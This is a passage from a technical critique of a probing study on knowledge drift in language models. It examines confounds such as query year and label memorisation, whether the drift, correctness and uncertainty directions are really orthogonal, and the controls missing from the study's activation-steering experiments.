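| 2026 | +3.5 | +1.5 |

Llama-2's score is higher on every prompt. For 2023 and 2024, its probe indicates drift and Qwen's does not, and the reverse does not occur in any year. P(A above B) is 1 if it compares the two scores prompt by prompt, even though neither probe has any information about coaches. If it compares every score from A with every score from B, as the accompanying Mann–Whitney test does, it is 0.88 for these four years, and 1 if the prompts cover only 2023 and 2024.

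The years in the prompts would show how much of the result this could explain. The paper doesn't list them, but the number of prompts gives some indication. Llama-2 has 1,219 questions labeled as drifted and Qwen-2.5 has 263, a difference of 956, and the test for this pair used 985 prompts. The numbers also add up across pairs, since 618 prompts for Llama-2 and Mistral plus 368 for Mistral and Qwen-2.5 makes 986. So the test appears to include nearly every question in the dataset whose correct holder took office between the two cutoffs. Such a question must ask about a year around or after the earlier cutoff, and many will ask about a year before the later one. The year therefore remains a possible explanation, and a year detector would produce the reported pattern on many of these prompts.

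The same count raises a more serious problem, because this pair would have had about 200 prompts, not 985, if Elbadry and colleagues had used only facts from the 20% test set. Unless they retrained the probes for this test, which they don't mention, Llama-2's probe had already been trained on most of these facts with the label "drifted", and Qwen's on many of the same facts with the label "not drifted". Two probes that had partly memorised their training labels would disagree in this way. Memorisation could also explain why the probability reaches 0.98 or more for pairs that include Gemma-2-9B, whose probe scores only 0.825 on unseen facts, although the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing.

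Mistral and Llama-3.1 are the most informative pair, because their stated cutoffs are only three months apart. P(A above B) is 0.992 over 128 prompts. The year can't easily explain this, since both probes were trained on the same range of years and should have learned similar thresholds. Memorised labels could explain it, because they would separate the two models regardless of what each had learned. The result would also fit Llama-3.1 having learned about changes from the last three months of 2023 that Mistral had not, but the independent estimates put the end of Llama-3.1's knowledge around March or April 2023. If they are even roughly right, Llama-3.1 had learned about few of these changes, and a probe that detected its knowledge should often have failed to separate it from Mistral.

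### Controls that would decide

Most of the following checks need only the existing questions, timelines and activations, and the simplest takes a few lines of code.

- **The year alone.** Train a classifier on the year in the question and nothing else, with the same controlled split. Its AUROC is the level that an activation probe has to beat, in place of 0.5.
- **Turnover.** Give a classifier the year, the relation, how often the post changed hands before the cutoff, and how long the holder at cutoff had served. All of this was knowable at the cutoff. If the activation probe scores no higher, there is no need to suppose that the model stores anything further about whether its answer has expired.
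- **Matched posts.** Pair a club that changed its coach after the cutoff with one that did not, and ask about the same year for both. The year and the relation can't help within a pair. A score near 0.5 would mean that the probe had relied on them. A clearly higher score would leave the habits of particular clubs, scheduled departures and leaked data as the main explanations.
- **A moving year.** Ask about one post in each year from 2023 to 2026. If the post changed hands in 2025, a probe that detects drift should give a low score for 2023 and 2024 and a high one afterwards. A probe that detects the year will give much the same rising curve for every post, including those that never changed.
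- **Exchanged labels.** Train a probe on Llama-2's activations to predict which questions have drifted for Qwen-2.5. If it does as well as the probe on Qwen's own activations, the score does not depend on anything specific to what Qwen-2.5 learned.

The cross-model test also needs to use only facts that neither probe has trained on, and to include posts that did not change hands between the two cutoffs. If Llama-2's probe also scores higher than Qwen's for a post that has had the same holder since 2015, the difference comes from how the probes were trained. If the two scores are about equal for such posts but still far apart for posts that changed hands, like PSG's, there is a much stronger case that the probe detects what each model has learned.

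## Testing whether drift has a direction of its own

The drift probe's weights define a direction in activation space. Elbadry and colleagues compared this direction with those of two other probes, one trained to predict whether the answer is correct and the other whether the model is uncertain. They report that the drift direction is nearly perpendicular to both, and conclude that drift is independent of correctness and uncertainty.

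"Independent" could mean that activations contain some information about drift that the correctness and uncertainty scores lack, or that those scores contain no information about drift at all. The claim that methods based on correctness or uncertainty cannot detect drift "by construction" holds only if the second is true, which is much harder to show. Strict statistical independence isn't possible with these labels, because a correct answer nearly rules out drift.

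The first version of the study reports five tests.

| Test | What it measures | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight cosine | The angle between two probes' weights | At most 0.136 |
| Score correlation | Whether two probes' scores rise and fall together | At most 0.20 |
| Projection | The change in drift AUROC after removing the other two probes' weights | At most 0.008 |
| Iterative removal | The change in drift AUROC after removing ten directions for correctness or uncertainty | At most 0.012 |
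| Difference of means | The angle between directions that join class averages | Cosines of 0.09 to 0.60 |

### The angle between the probes

If w_d and w_c are the weights of the drift and correctness probes, their cosine is

cos(w_d, w_c) = (w_d · w_c) / (‖w_d‖ ‖w_c‖).

The largest value in the study's main comparison, 0.136, corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, though, almost any two directions are close to perpendicular. If one direction is the first axis and the other is a random vector of length 1, their cosine is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's 4,096 coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/4,096. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.136 is almost nine standard deviations from zero, so those two probes overlap more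 than random directions would, although the overlap is small.

A more useful baseline would be the cosine between two probes for the same thing. Elbadry and colleagues could split their facts in half and train a drift probe on each half. Training noise would keep the cosine between the two probes below 1, perhaps far below. Suppose it were 0.3, both for the two drift probes and for two correctness probes trained the same way. The usual correction for noise would then divide the measured cosine between the drift and correctness probes by √(0.3 × 0.3), raising it from 0.136 to 0.45.

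Some evidence suggests that probes for the same thing can be this far apart. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained correctness probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and on HaluEval, a set of passages with questions and answers. The absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.08. The TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, worse than guessing, while probes trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99. Under the cosine test, the two directions would count as independent properties, even though both sets of probes were trained to detect correctness.

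A drift probe that is perpendicular to one correctness probe may still overlap with another. Cho and colleagues trained probes on several datasets together and found that they generalized better. For chat-trained models, the average AUROC on unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.39–0.66 to 0.73–0.91. A probe trained this way would be a better comparison for drift.

Comparing probes from different layers may also lower the cosines. Elbadry and colleagues report that the drift and correctness probes work at adjacent layers in Llama-2 and Llama-3.1, which suggests that the layers are further apart in the other four models. Cho and colleagues found that correctness weights are similar within a stage of the network but much less so across stages. Training all three probes at the same layer would remove this problem.

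### Whether the scores move together

Each probe turns an activation h into a score, w · h. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how their numbers vary together, the correlation between the drift and correctness scores is

r = w_dᵀ Σ w_c / √(w_dᵀ Σ w_d × w_cᵀ Σ w_c).

If all the numbers in the activation varied by the same amount and independently of each other, Σ would cancel and r would equal the cosine. Otherwise, r and the cosine can be very different.

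Suppose again that the residual stream has only two numbers. The first, x, is 1 if the question has drifted and 0 if not. The second, y, is 1 if the model is uncertain and 0 if it is confident. Ten questions have the following values.

| | Uncertain (y = 1) | Confident (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted (x = 1) | 4 | 1 |
| Not drifted (x = 0) | 1 | 4 |

The best drift probe has the weights (1, 0) and the best uncertainty probe has (0, 1), so they are perpendicular. But their scores have a correlation of 0.6, because drifted questions are usually the uncertain ones. In a random pair of one drifted and one undrifted question, the drifted one has the higher uncertainty score 64% of the time and ties 32% of the time, so the uncertainty score detects drift with an AUROC of 0.80. A method can therefore detect drift fairly well even if its weights are perpendicular to the drift probe's.

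The score correlation is therefore a better test of blindness than the cosine. Elbadry and colleagues report correlations of at most 0.20 for any pair that includes drift. For correctness and uncertainty, which they expect to be related, the correlation ranges from −0.13 in Llama-2 to −0.40 in Llama-3.1.

A low correlation between drift and correctness is partly a result of how rarely these models answer correctly. Llama-2's labels include 1,219 answers to drifted questions, all wrong, and 2,020 answers to other questions, of which 279 are correct. With these labels, a perfect drift detector and a perfect correctness detector would have a correlation of only −0.24. The same calculation gives −0.08 for Qwen-2.5 and values in between for the other four models. These counts cover all query years, so the figures for the controlled split will differ somewhat. Correlations of up to 0.20 are about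 as large as perfect detectors would produce, so they don't show that the network represents drift and correctness separately.

### Removing the other two directions

For the projection test, Elbadry and colleagues removed the part of each activation that lies along the correctness and uncertainty weights. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span those two directions, the new activation is

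h′ = h − U Uᵀ h.

They then retrained the drift probe on h′. They give 0.008 as the upper limit on the change in score across the whole test, and their table shows a change of 0.001 or less for drift in every model. Removing two random directions rarely changed the score by more than 0.0006.

The result shows that a drift probe can work without those two directions, but the directions may still carry information about drift. In the example with ten questions, y alone detects drift with an AUROC of 0.80, but removing y leaves x untouched, so the drift probe stays perfect.

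It is also unclear how much information about correctness and uncertainty the projection removed, because a classifier's weights don't show which of its inputs carry the information. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), the standard source on this point, describes a recording with two channels. The first picks up a brain signal and the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The second channel gets as much weight as the first because it helps cancel the heartbeat, even though it contains none of the brain signal.

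They call the weights a filter and the signal's actual footprint in the channels an activation pattern, and give a formula for converting one into the other. For a single classifier, the pattern is proportional to Σw. In their second example, the averages of the two classes are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel differs between them. The noise has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30, and the best weights are proportional to (1, 2). Multiplying these weights by the noise covariance gives

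(1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (0.42, 0),

which correctly points along the first channel alone. (Using the full covariance of the data gives the same direction.) According to Haufe and colleagues, weights can stand in for patterns only when the channels are uncorrelated, which hardly ever happens in brain data. There is little reason to expect it of a residual stream either.

With the same numbers, the best classifier has weights (1, 2) and an AUROC of 0.999. Projecting out those weights still leaves a difference of (2.4, −1.2) between the class averages, and a retrained classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.97. Projecting out the first channel instead, where the averages differ, lowers the AUROC to 0.5.

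*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves the general rule that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because, for the usual kinds of loss, a linear classifier's average loss is at least as high as it would be if every activation were replaced by its class average. If those averages were equal, the classifier would then receive the same input every time, so it couldn't beat a constant guess. A projection that erases a yes-or-no label must therefore remove the direction between the two class averages. Elbadry and colleagues removed the direction of the probe weights, which may be quite different.

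### Removing ten directions, and the missing control

The fourth test goes further by using iterative null-space projection. Elbadry and colleagues trained a classifier for correctness, projected out its weights, trained a new classifier on what was left, and so on ten times:

h⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = h⁽ⁱ⁾ − wᵢ (wᵢ · h⁽ⁱ⁾) / (wᵢ · wᵢ).

They then trained the drift probe on the result, and repeated the procedure for uncertainty. The table shows how much the drift probe's AUROC fell, and negative numbers are small gains. The last column is the 95th percentile when the ten directions are random.

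| Model | Correctness removed | Uncertainty removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.001 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.002 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

According to the caption in the first version, every loss is below one point of AUROC, but two are slightly above it. Elbadry and colleagues also argue that the losses are smaller than the margins of error of the drift scores. Those margins reflect the choice of test questions, but this comparison uses the same questions before and after. The random baseline is a better comparison, and the losses in the two Llama models are about ten times what chance would produce. They are still small in practice, since a drift probe that drops from 0.93 to 0.92 performs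 almost as well as before.

A small loss could mean that drift has little to do with correctness, or that the ten rounds left most of the information about correctness in place. Suppose 100 of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream reflect correctness. A classifier with few non-zero weights might use five of them in each round. Ten rounds would then leave at least 50 untouched, and a drift probe could still use any correlation between them and drift.

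The results for correctness and uncertainty give some idea of how sensitive the test is. Elbadry and colleagues regard these two as related, yet removing ten directions for one changed the other's AUROC by at most 0.020, and the change stood out in only three of the six models. A loss of 0.012 therefore can't count as evidence of no relationship.

The study needs a positive control in which the same procedure removes the drift directions themselves. If the drift score then fell to about 0.5, that would show the procedure works and make the small losses in the table informative. Those losses would mean very little if the score stayed at 0.9. The first version reports no such control. Cho and colleagues did run one for correctness, using a method that searches for the most damaging direction to remove, and correctness detection fell to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models they tested.

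A control based on class averages might not give an AUROC of exactly 0.5. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still do better than chance when the two classes have equal averages, because AUROC depends on ranking. For example, if four undrifted questions all score 0 and four drifted ones score −1, −1, −1 and 3, both groups average 0, but a detector that treats low scores as a sign of drift would have an AUROC of 0.75.

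### When the class averages overlap

For the last test, Elbadry and colleagues used difference-of-means directions. The table gives their cosines alongside those of the trained probes.

| Model | Averages: drift and correctness | Averages: drift and uncertainty | Averages: correctness and uncertainty | Probes: drift and correctness | Probes: drift and uncertainty | Probes: correctness and uncertainty |
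|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −0.27 | 0.60 | −0.75 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.45 | 0.09 | −0.37 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.39 | 0.35 | −0.92 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.15 | 0.30 | −0.74 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.23 | 0.29 | −0.87 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.20 | 0.52 | −0.79 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.13 |

In every model, the average activation for drifted questions is shifted towards wrong answers and towards uncertainty. The cosine of 0.60 in Llama-2 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees. The first version nevertheless presents this test as confirmation that drift is independent, and the caption describes drift as orthogonal to the other two "under either method", although that is true only of the trained probes.

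In the probe columns, Llama-2's cosine between drift and correctness is 0.01, but the study's main comparison gives 0.136 for the same pair. Different layers or training questions could explain this, but Elbadry and colleagues don't say which. The probes for correctness and uncertainty are also nearly perpendicular in every model, although their averages point in nearly opposite directions in most models. Since the probes look separate even for a pair that the researchers consider related, nearly perpendicular probes are weak evidence that drift is separate.

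Elbadry and colleagues attribute the overlap between the averages to confounding. Suppose some feature is active whenever a question is about an obscure club. Models are often wrong and uncertain about such clubs, so the feature shifts both averages. A trained probe can give that feature little weight and rely on features specific to its own label. They therefore regard the probe's weights as the purer direction.

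The example with ten questions shows that this can happen. The average activation is (1, 0.8) for the drifted questions and (0, 0.2) for the others, a difference of (1, 0.6). For uncertainty, the difference is (0.6, 1). The cosine between the two differences is 0.88, although the probe weights are perpendicular and each number in the activation encodes just one property. The differences are similar only because drifted questions tend to be uncertain.

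A rival reading is that the averages matter more than the weights. *LEACE* ties all linearly available information to differences between class averages, and Haufe and colleagues show that such a difference is the pattern, the part of the activation that changes with the label. Cho and colleagues give direct evidence for correctness. They reduced activations to a few dimensions and classified each answer by whether it was closer to the average correct answer or the average incorrect one. In nine models, this came within 0.02 AUROC of a trained probe. Even in the full residual stream, the difference of means reached 0.72 to 0.91. The paper's main finding is that the shift between averages is most of the correctness signal, though the first version cites it in support of the confounding explanation.

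A correctness detector built from averages would point partly along the drift direction. In Mistral, where that cosine is −0.45, it would probably give drifted questions lower scores than others. Such a detector would pick up drift whether the overlap comes from obscure clubs or from something more fundamental.

Both readings can be true, since the weights show how best to predict a label and the averages show what changes along with it. Computing the drift averages from wrong answers only, and comparing posts that are about equally well known, would reduce the confounding. If drift still overlapped with uncertainty, neither accuracy nor fame could be the main reason for the overlap.

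### Whether correctness and uncertainty are separate from each other

Elbadry and colleagues describe drift as a third axis, in addition to two that earlier work had separated. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated those two using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands.

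The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They sorted the answers by correctness and entropy, keeping only the quarter with the lowest entropy (confident) and the quarter with the highest (uncertain). A feature counts as an uncertainty feature if it is more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones, and as an incorrectness feature if it is more active on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones. Features that meet both conditions are called "confounded".

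To see what the features do, Patel and colleagues set them to zero and measured the change in accuracy and entropy.

| Feature type | Number in Llama-3.1 | Number in Gemma-2 | Effect of suppressing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 | Accuracy falls, by 10 points for the worst single feature in Llama and 9 in Gemma |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | 3,778 | Almost no change on average |
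| Both (confounded) | 102 | 934 | With 55 selected features in Llama, accuracy rises from 61.9% to 63.0% and entropy falls from 0.82 to 0.21 |

They conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model. The different effects of suppression support some kind of distinction, and the pattern is similar in both models. But the features specific to incorrectness are barely better than chance at predicting whether an answer is correct. Three confounded features from a single layer of Llama predict it with an AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.81 achieved by the output's entropy. Most of the usable information about correctness in this experiment is therefore in features that also respond to uncertainty.

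Membership in the incorrectness group also depends heavily on how the answers are split. When Patel and colleagues split them at the median entropy, so that none were left out, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features and 16% of Gemma's stayed in the group, and most of the others moved into the confounded group. The researchers tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the original 255 may have been included by chance. The large fall in entropy is not strong evidence either, because a model can become more confident without changing which answer it ranks first.

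How closely correctness and uncertainty are related also depends on the questions. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are chosen to attract confident mistakes, Cho and colleagues found that methods based on a model's output scored between 0.44 and 0.64 at detecting correct answers, while probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. On three sets of more ordinary questions, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true scored 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as the internal method. If the relation between correctness and uncertainty varies this much between datasets, drift's relation to either of them may too, and Elbadry and colleagues measured it on only four kinds of post.

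### Does blindness follow?

A detector can't detect drift if its scores separate drifted from undrifted questions no better than chance. The direct test is to use the correctness or uncertainty score as a drift detector and compute its AUROC. The angle between two sets of weights can't establish this, as the example with ten questions shows, and the removal tests measure what is left after a removal.

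Elbadry and colleagues ran this test, but not all of their results support their conclusion. In one figure, the correctness score detects drift in Mistral with an AUROC of 0.71, while SAPLMA, another correctness detector, scores 0.47. If the network's geometry prevented correctness detectors from detecting drift, the result shouldn't depend on which one is used. By the calculation in the section on confidence checks, a flawless detector of wrong answers would score only about 0.58 on Mistral, so a score of 0.71 suggests that the probe also responds to something else related to drift. That could be the year in the question, especially if the figure includes years before the cutoff.

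The revised abstract makes a narrower claim but still describes the directions as nearly perpendicular. It reports that earlier methods score between 0.49 and 0.56. It still cites the angle as evidence that drift is "encoded separately from whether the model is correct or unsure", and gives this as the reason earlier methods missed drift.

The drift probe's average of 0.89 is well above the 0.58 or so that a perfect detector of wrong answers would reach. This is a simpler argument that the probe does more than detect wrong answers, because it doesn't rely on the angle between the probes.

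## Steering models along directions for time and drift

The drift probe finds a difference in Llama-2's activations that later layers may not use, and steering tests whether they do.

### What adding and removing a direction test

Adding a direction d̂ of length 1 changes an activation h to h + αd̂, where α sets how far the activation moves. Removing the direction subtracts the part of h that lies along it, as in the projection tests. If adding the direction changes the answer, later layers can respond to it. If removing the direction changes the answer, the model was probably relying on something along it.

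A probe can read a direction that the model doesn't use. Suppose the residual stream has three numbers, and drifted questions produce (2, 2, 5) while all others produce (0, 0, 5). A probe on the first number detects drift perfectly. If later layers choose a name from the third number alone, editing the first number doesn't change the answer. If they use the sum of the first two, removing the first halves that sum for drifted questions, which may or may not change the answer. In both cases, a new probe could still detect drift perfectly from the second number.

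*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a similar result in a real model, where removing a probe's direction affected behaviour but did not erase the information the probe had detected. The paper therefore argues that removing a single direction can't show whether a model needs that information.

Removing a direction can also fail to change behaviour because the activation has only a small component along it. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which examines whether a model picks an option by its name or its description, removed a probe's direction and found no drop in the behaviour it was studying. The edit moved the relevant logit difference by only 0.11 on average, compared with 0.20 for a random direction and a standard deviation of 18 across items, so the paper rightly draws no conclusion from the null result.

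A third possibility is that the model has a usable direction but the probe found a different one. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests for this with people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had already found a direction that changes the year the model gives. If a probe's direction fails to steer there, the problem is the probe. The paper finds that probes trained without a penalty on their weights tend to rely on features that don't steer well. Nobody has found a comparable direction for drift, so a failure to steer drift is harder to interpret.

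Adding a direction has the opposite weakness, because a large enough vector in almost any direction will disrupt an answer. The result means little until researchers compare it with the effect of adding random vectors of the same length.

### A perfect detector that steers the wrong way

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues at the Italian company Alomana report that steering the chat version of Gemma-2-2B works well along one direction but not along another.

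The successful case concerns formatting. When asked for JSON data, the model always wraps its output in code-block markers. Galeone and colleagues built a direction by subtracting the model's output weights for the marker from those for an opening brace. Adding this direction at layers 20 to 25 eliminated the markers on every query, although each addition was only 0.6% of the activation's length. None of 100 random directions of the same length had this effect.

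The test for invented answers used 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real things. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000. The model still made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about nonexistent things.

The difference of means between fake and real questions also separated the two sets perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often, so it invented more answers. A second detector came from the output weights for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", minus those for confident ones such as "The". Adding this detector reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40%, and the model still answered all 50 real questions.

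The paper's summary that the detecting direction "barely steers behavior" is too broad, because one detector steers the model the wrong way and the other has a considerable effect. The second may work simply because it makes the model more likely to begin with a word like "Unfortunately", which naturally leads to a refusal. If so, its effect wouldn't show that the model's information about fake names normally affects whether it answers.

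Galeone and colleagues attribute the gap to the last layers, where the activation mostly promotes the name in the question. For the Norlandia question, their reading of layer 25 gives the fragment "Nor" a probability of about 99%. Removing the detection direction barely changed that prediction.

They then rotated the second detector by 15 degrees towards a direction for refusing. Compared with no steering, steering along the rotated direction raised refusals on harder questions from 40% to 73% for obviously fake names, and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions such as the Treaty of Valmora. Answers got worse on only one of 55 real questions. But the rotation itself may have added little. In a smaller trial with 20 fake questions, the model refused 85% with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one, a difference of one question.

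The angle between the detecting and refusing directions was about 83 degrees, but it didn't predict behaviour. Llama-3.2-1B has a similar angle and refused all the fake questions without steering. The formatting detector built from activations is also nearly perpendicular to the direction that steers formatting. This is another reason not to use the angles between the drift, correctness and uncertainty directions to infer what a model can do with them.

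### Removing the drift direction

Elbadry and colleagues steered with a different direction from the one their drift probe uses. They took the average activation for stale answers about heads of government, subtracted the average for stable-correct answers about the same kind of post, and scaled the result to length 1. Using one kind of post keeps differences between politicians and football coaches out of the direction. But they don't report how close this direction is to the probe's weights, so these experiments can't show whether the model uses what the probe detects.

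The direction may also reflect correctness, since every stale answer is wrong and every stable-correct answer is right. Elbadry and colleagues respond that its cosine with the weights of the correctness and uncertainty probes is at most 0.18, compared with up to 0.92 for unrestricted averages. However, the 0.92 appears to be the cosine between the correctness and uncertainty averages in Llama-3.1, which is a different comparison. It would be more useful to compare the new direction with the difference of means for correctness.

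They first removed the direction at the layer where the drift probe scored best on the controlled split. The table shows how many answers changed.

| Model | Stale recall | Stable-correct | Confabulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 37 | 4 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 10 of 237 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 of 58 | 2 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 23 of 258 |
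| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 75 | 2 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 21 of 275 |

(Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2-9B are missing because of limits on which examples qualified.)

The first version of the study concludes that removing the direction "produces no output changes", which is true only of Llama-2. In Mistral and Llama-3.1 together, removal changed 9% of stale answers, 14% of confabulations and 2% of correct answers. If the direction were specific to staleness, removing it should have changed stale answers most.

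Average entropy in the study follows the same order, with correct answers lowest and confabulations highest. When two names have nearly equal scores, a small disturbance can reverse their order, so removing any direction should change uncertain answers more often than confident ones. Removing random directions would show how many changes to expect from this alone. Elbadry and colleagues ran random controls for their projection tests but report none for steering. *Refit the Probe* uses a stricter control, with 200 random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction.

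If steering changed the answer from Tuchel to Galtier, who coached PSG at Llama-2's cutoff, that would also suggest that the direction affects which coach the model retrieves, while a change to someone who never coached the club would suggest that steering simply disrupts the model's answers.

### Adding it

In the second experiment, Elbadry and colleagues added the direction with α equal to the average length of an activation. The table shows the average change in two logits on questions with stale answers. For a question about PSG's coach in 2026, for example, these are the logits for Tuchel and Luis Enrique.

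| Model | Stale answer | Current holder |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −3.50 | +0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.56 | +0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.74 | +0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −2.70 | +0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −6.51 | +4.04 |

The stale answer's logit fell in all five models, while the current holder's rose or stayed about the same. In Llama-2, the gap between them narrowed by 3.53, which multiplies the current holder's probability relative to the stale answer's by about 34. The current holder could still rank far below the model's top answer, and the study doesn't report how many answers changed.

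Elbadry and colleagues call the direction "latent-but-activatable" because removing it does little and adding it does a lot. Most directions would probably look that way under this test, because the two edits differ so much in size. If an activation has no preferred direction, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically carries about 1/64 of the activation's length, so removing it changes the activation by under 2%. Their addition changes the activation by 100%. By comparison, the pushes that eliminated code-block markers in the Alomana study come to under 4% of the activation's length, even summed over six layers.

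Part of the fall in the stale answer's logit may come from the rescaling that these models apply before computing logits. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation and equally long, their sum is √2 times as long as the original, so rescaling it to the usual length shrinks the original part to 71% of its length. A stale answer with a logit of 12 would fall by 3.5, to 8.5, while a name with a logit near 0 would hardly move. These starting logits are made up, and the calculation ignores the remaining layers, but it produces a pattern much like Llama-2's without using any information about time. Rescaling can't explain the result for Gemma-2-9B, where the current holder's logit rose by 4.04.

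There is also a selection effect. The model's answer is the name that already had the highest score, so a strong disturbance is more likely to lower that score than to raise it.

The results for other answers fit this explanation. On stable-correct questions, the correct answer's logit fell and past holders' logits rose in three of the five models. On confabulations, the invented name's logit fell and the current holder's rose in four of five. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the direction encodes competition between holders rather than staleness in particular. Dropping the staleness claim is reasonable, but their evidence for competition is also incomplete. They would need to show that logits rise more for other holders of the same post than for unrelated names. For PSG, they could compare Pochettino and Galtier with Jürgen Klopp, who never coached the club.

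Subtracting the direction lowered the logits of both the stale answer and the current holder, and spread probability over the rest of the vocabulary. Elbadry and colleagues take the difference between adding and subtracting the direction as a sign of structure. A random direction can also raise a name's logit when added and lower it when subtracted, so this comparison also needs a random-direction control.

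The choice of layer may have weakened both experiments. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) trained a probe for temporal preference in Qwen3-4B. The probe's accuracy rose with depth to 99.2% at layer 26, but steering influenced behaviour most at other layers. Elbadry and colleagues steered Llama-2 at layer 24 of 32, although they report that the model has chosen among the stored holders by layer 19. Testing each layer would show whether the result was 0 of 300 because Llama-2 doesn't use the direction or because the edit came too late.

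### Steering towards a year

A more practical kind of steering tries to make a model answer as of a chosen year. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025), in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, did this with the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Their method needs no training:

1. Run the model on the text "2022" and record its activations at an early layer.
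2. Multiply them by 4. In one variant, also subtract twice the activations for the word "recent".
3. Run the model on an undated question and add the result to the first token positions at the same layer.

They also tried smaller pushes at several consecutive layers, starting from layer 4.

When asked for the current prime minister of Japan, Llama-2-7B named Yoshihide Suga. When steered towards 2022, it named Fumio Kishida. Kishida had replaced Suga in October 2021, almost a year before the model's cutoff, so the model had learned the newer answer and steering helped produce it. The same method couldn't get the model to name Luis Enrique as PSG's coach in 2024.

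Govindan and colleagues tested the method on heads of government in about 175 countries. They scored each answer by F1, which measures how many words it shares with the correct name. The table gives averages out of 100, with the best steering result for each model and year.

| Model | Target year | Undated question | Year in the question | Undated question, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2010 | 18.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
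| Llama-2-13B | 2010 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 56.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 2010 | 20.0 | 55.6 | 63.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2020 | 52.3 | 59.7 | 60.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2020 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 67.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 2020 | 43.4 | 68.3 | 69.4 |

Writing the year in the question achieves much of the gain that steering gives over an undated question. Steering beats dated questions by between 1 and 11 points. Some of the smaller leads may be luck, because Govindan and colleagues chose the best layers and the best of several vectors using these same questions, but tried only one wording of the dated question.

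On a broader set of 1,000 questions, including winners of competitions and awards, steering raised the 70-billion-parameter model's F1 for 2021 to 34.5, from 23.9 with undated prompts and 29.7 with dated ones. The abstract reports these as gains of 44% and 16%. F1 measures word overlap, which is rough for this set because some answers are years, and the paper estimates that any year this century scores about 0.5 out of 1. On the full set of 9,000 questions, steering worked about as well as fine-tuning the model to answer for a given year.

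A second score in the study roughly indicates which errors steering corrects. It is each answer's best match with any head of government of that country between 1945 and 2020. Subtracting the score for 2020 from this second score estimates how often the model named a real leader from the wrong year. Subtracting the second score from 100 gives a rough estimate of how often the answer matched no recorded leader. The arrows show the change when an undated question is steered towards 2020.

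| Model | Leader in 2020 | Leader in another year | No recorded leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.3 → 60.6 | 17.9 → 11.5 | 29.8 → 27.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 55.1 → 67.9 | 17.8 → 8.1 | 27.1 → 24.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 43.4 → 69.4 | 28.0 → 5.0 | 28.6 → 25.6 |

Steering mostly corrected answers that named a real leader from the wrong year. Answers that matched nobody (the last column) fell by only two or three points, and even that probably overestimates the drop in invented answers. The records stop in 2020, so a correct name from 2021 or 2022 also counts as matching nobody, and steering towards 2020 would replace some of those names. The column also includes refusals and misspellings. Labelling each answer as stale or invented, as Elbadry and colleagues did, would give a much clearer result.

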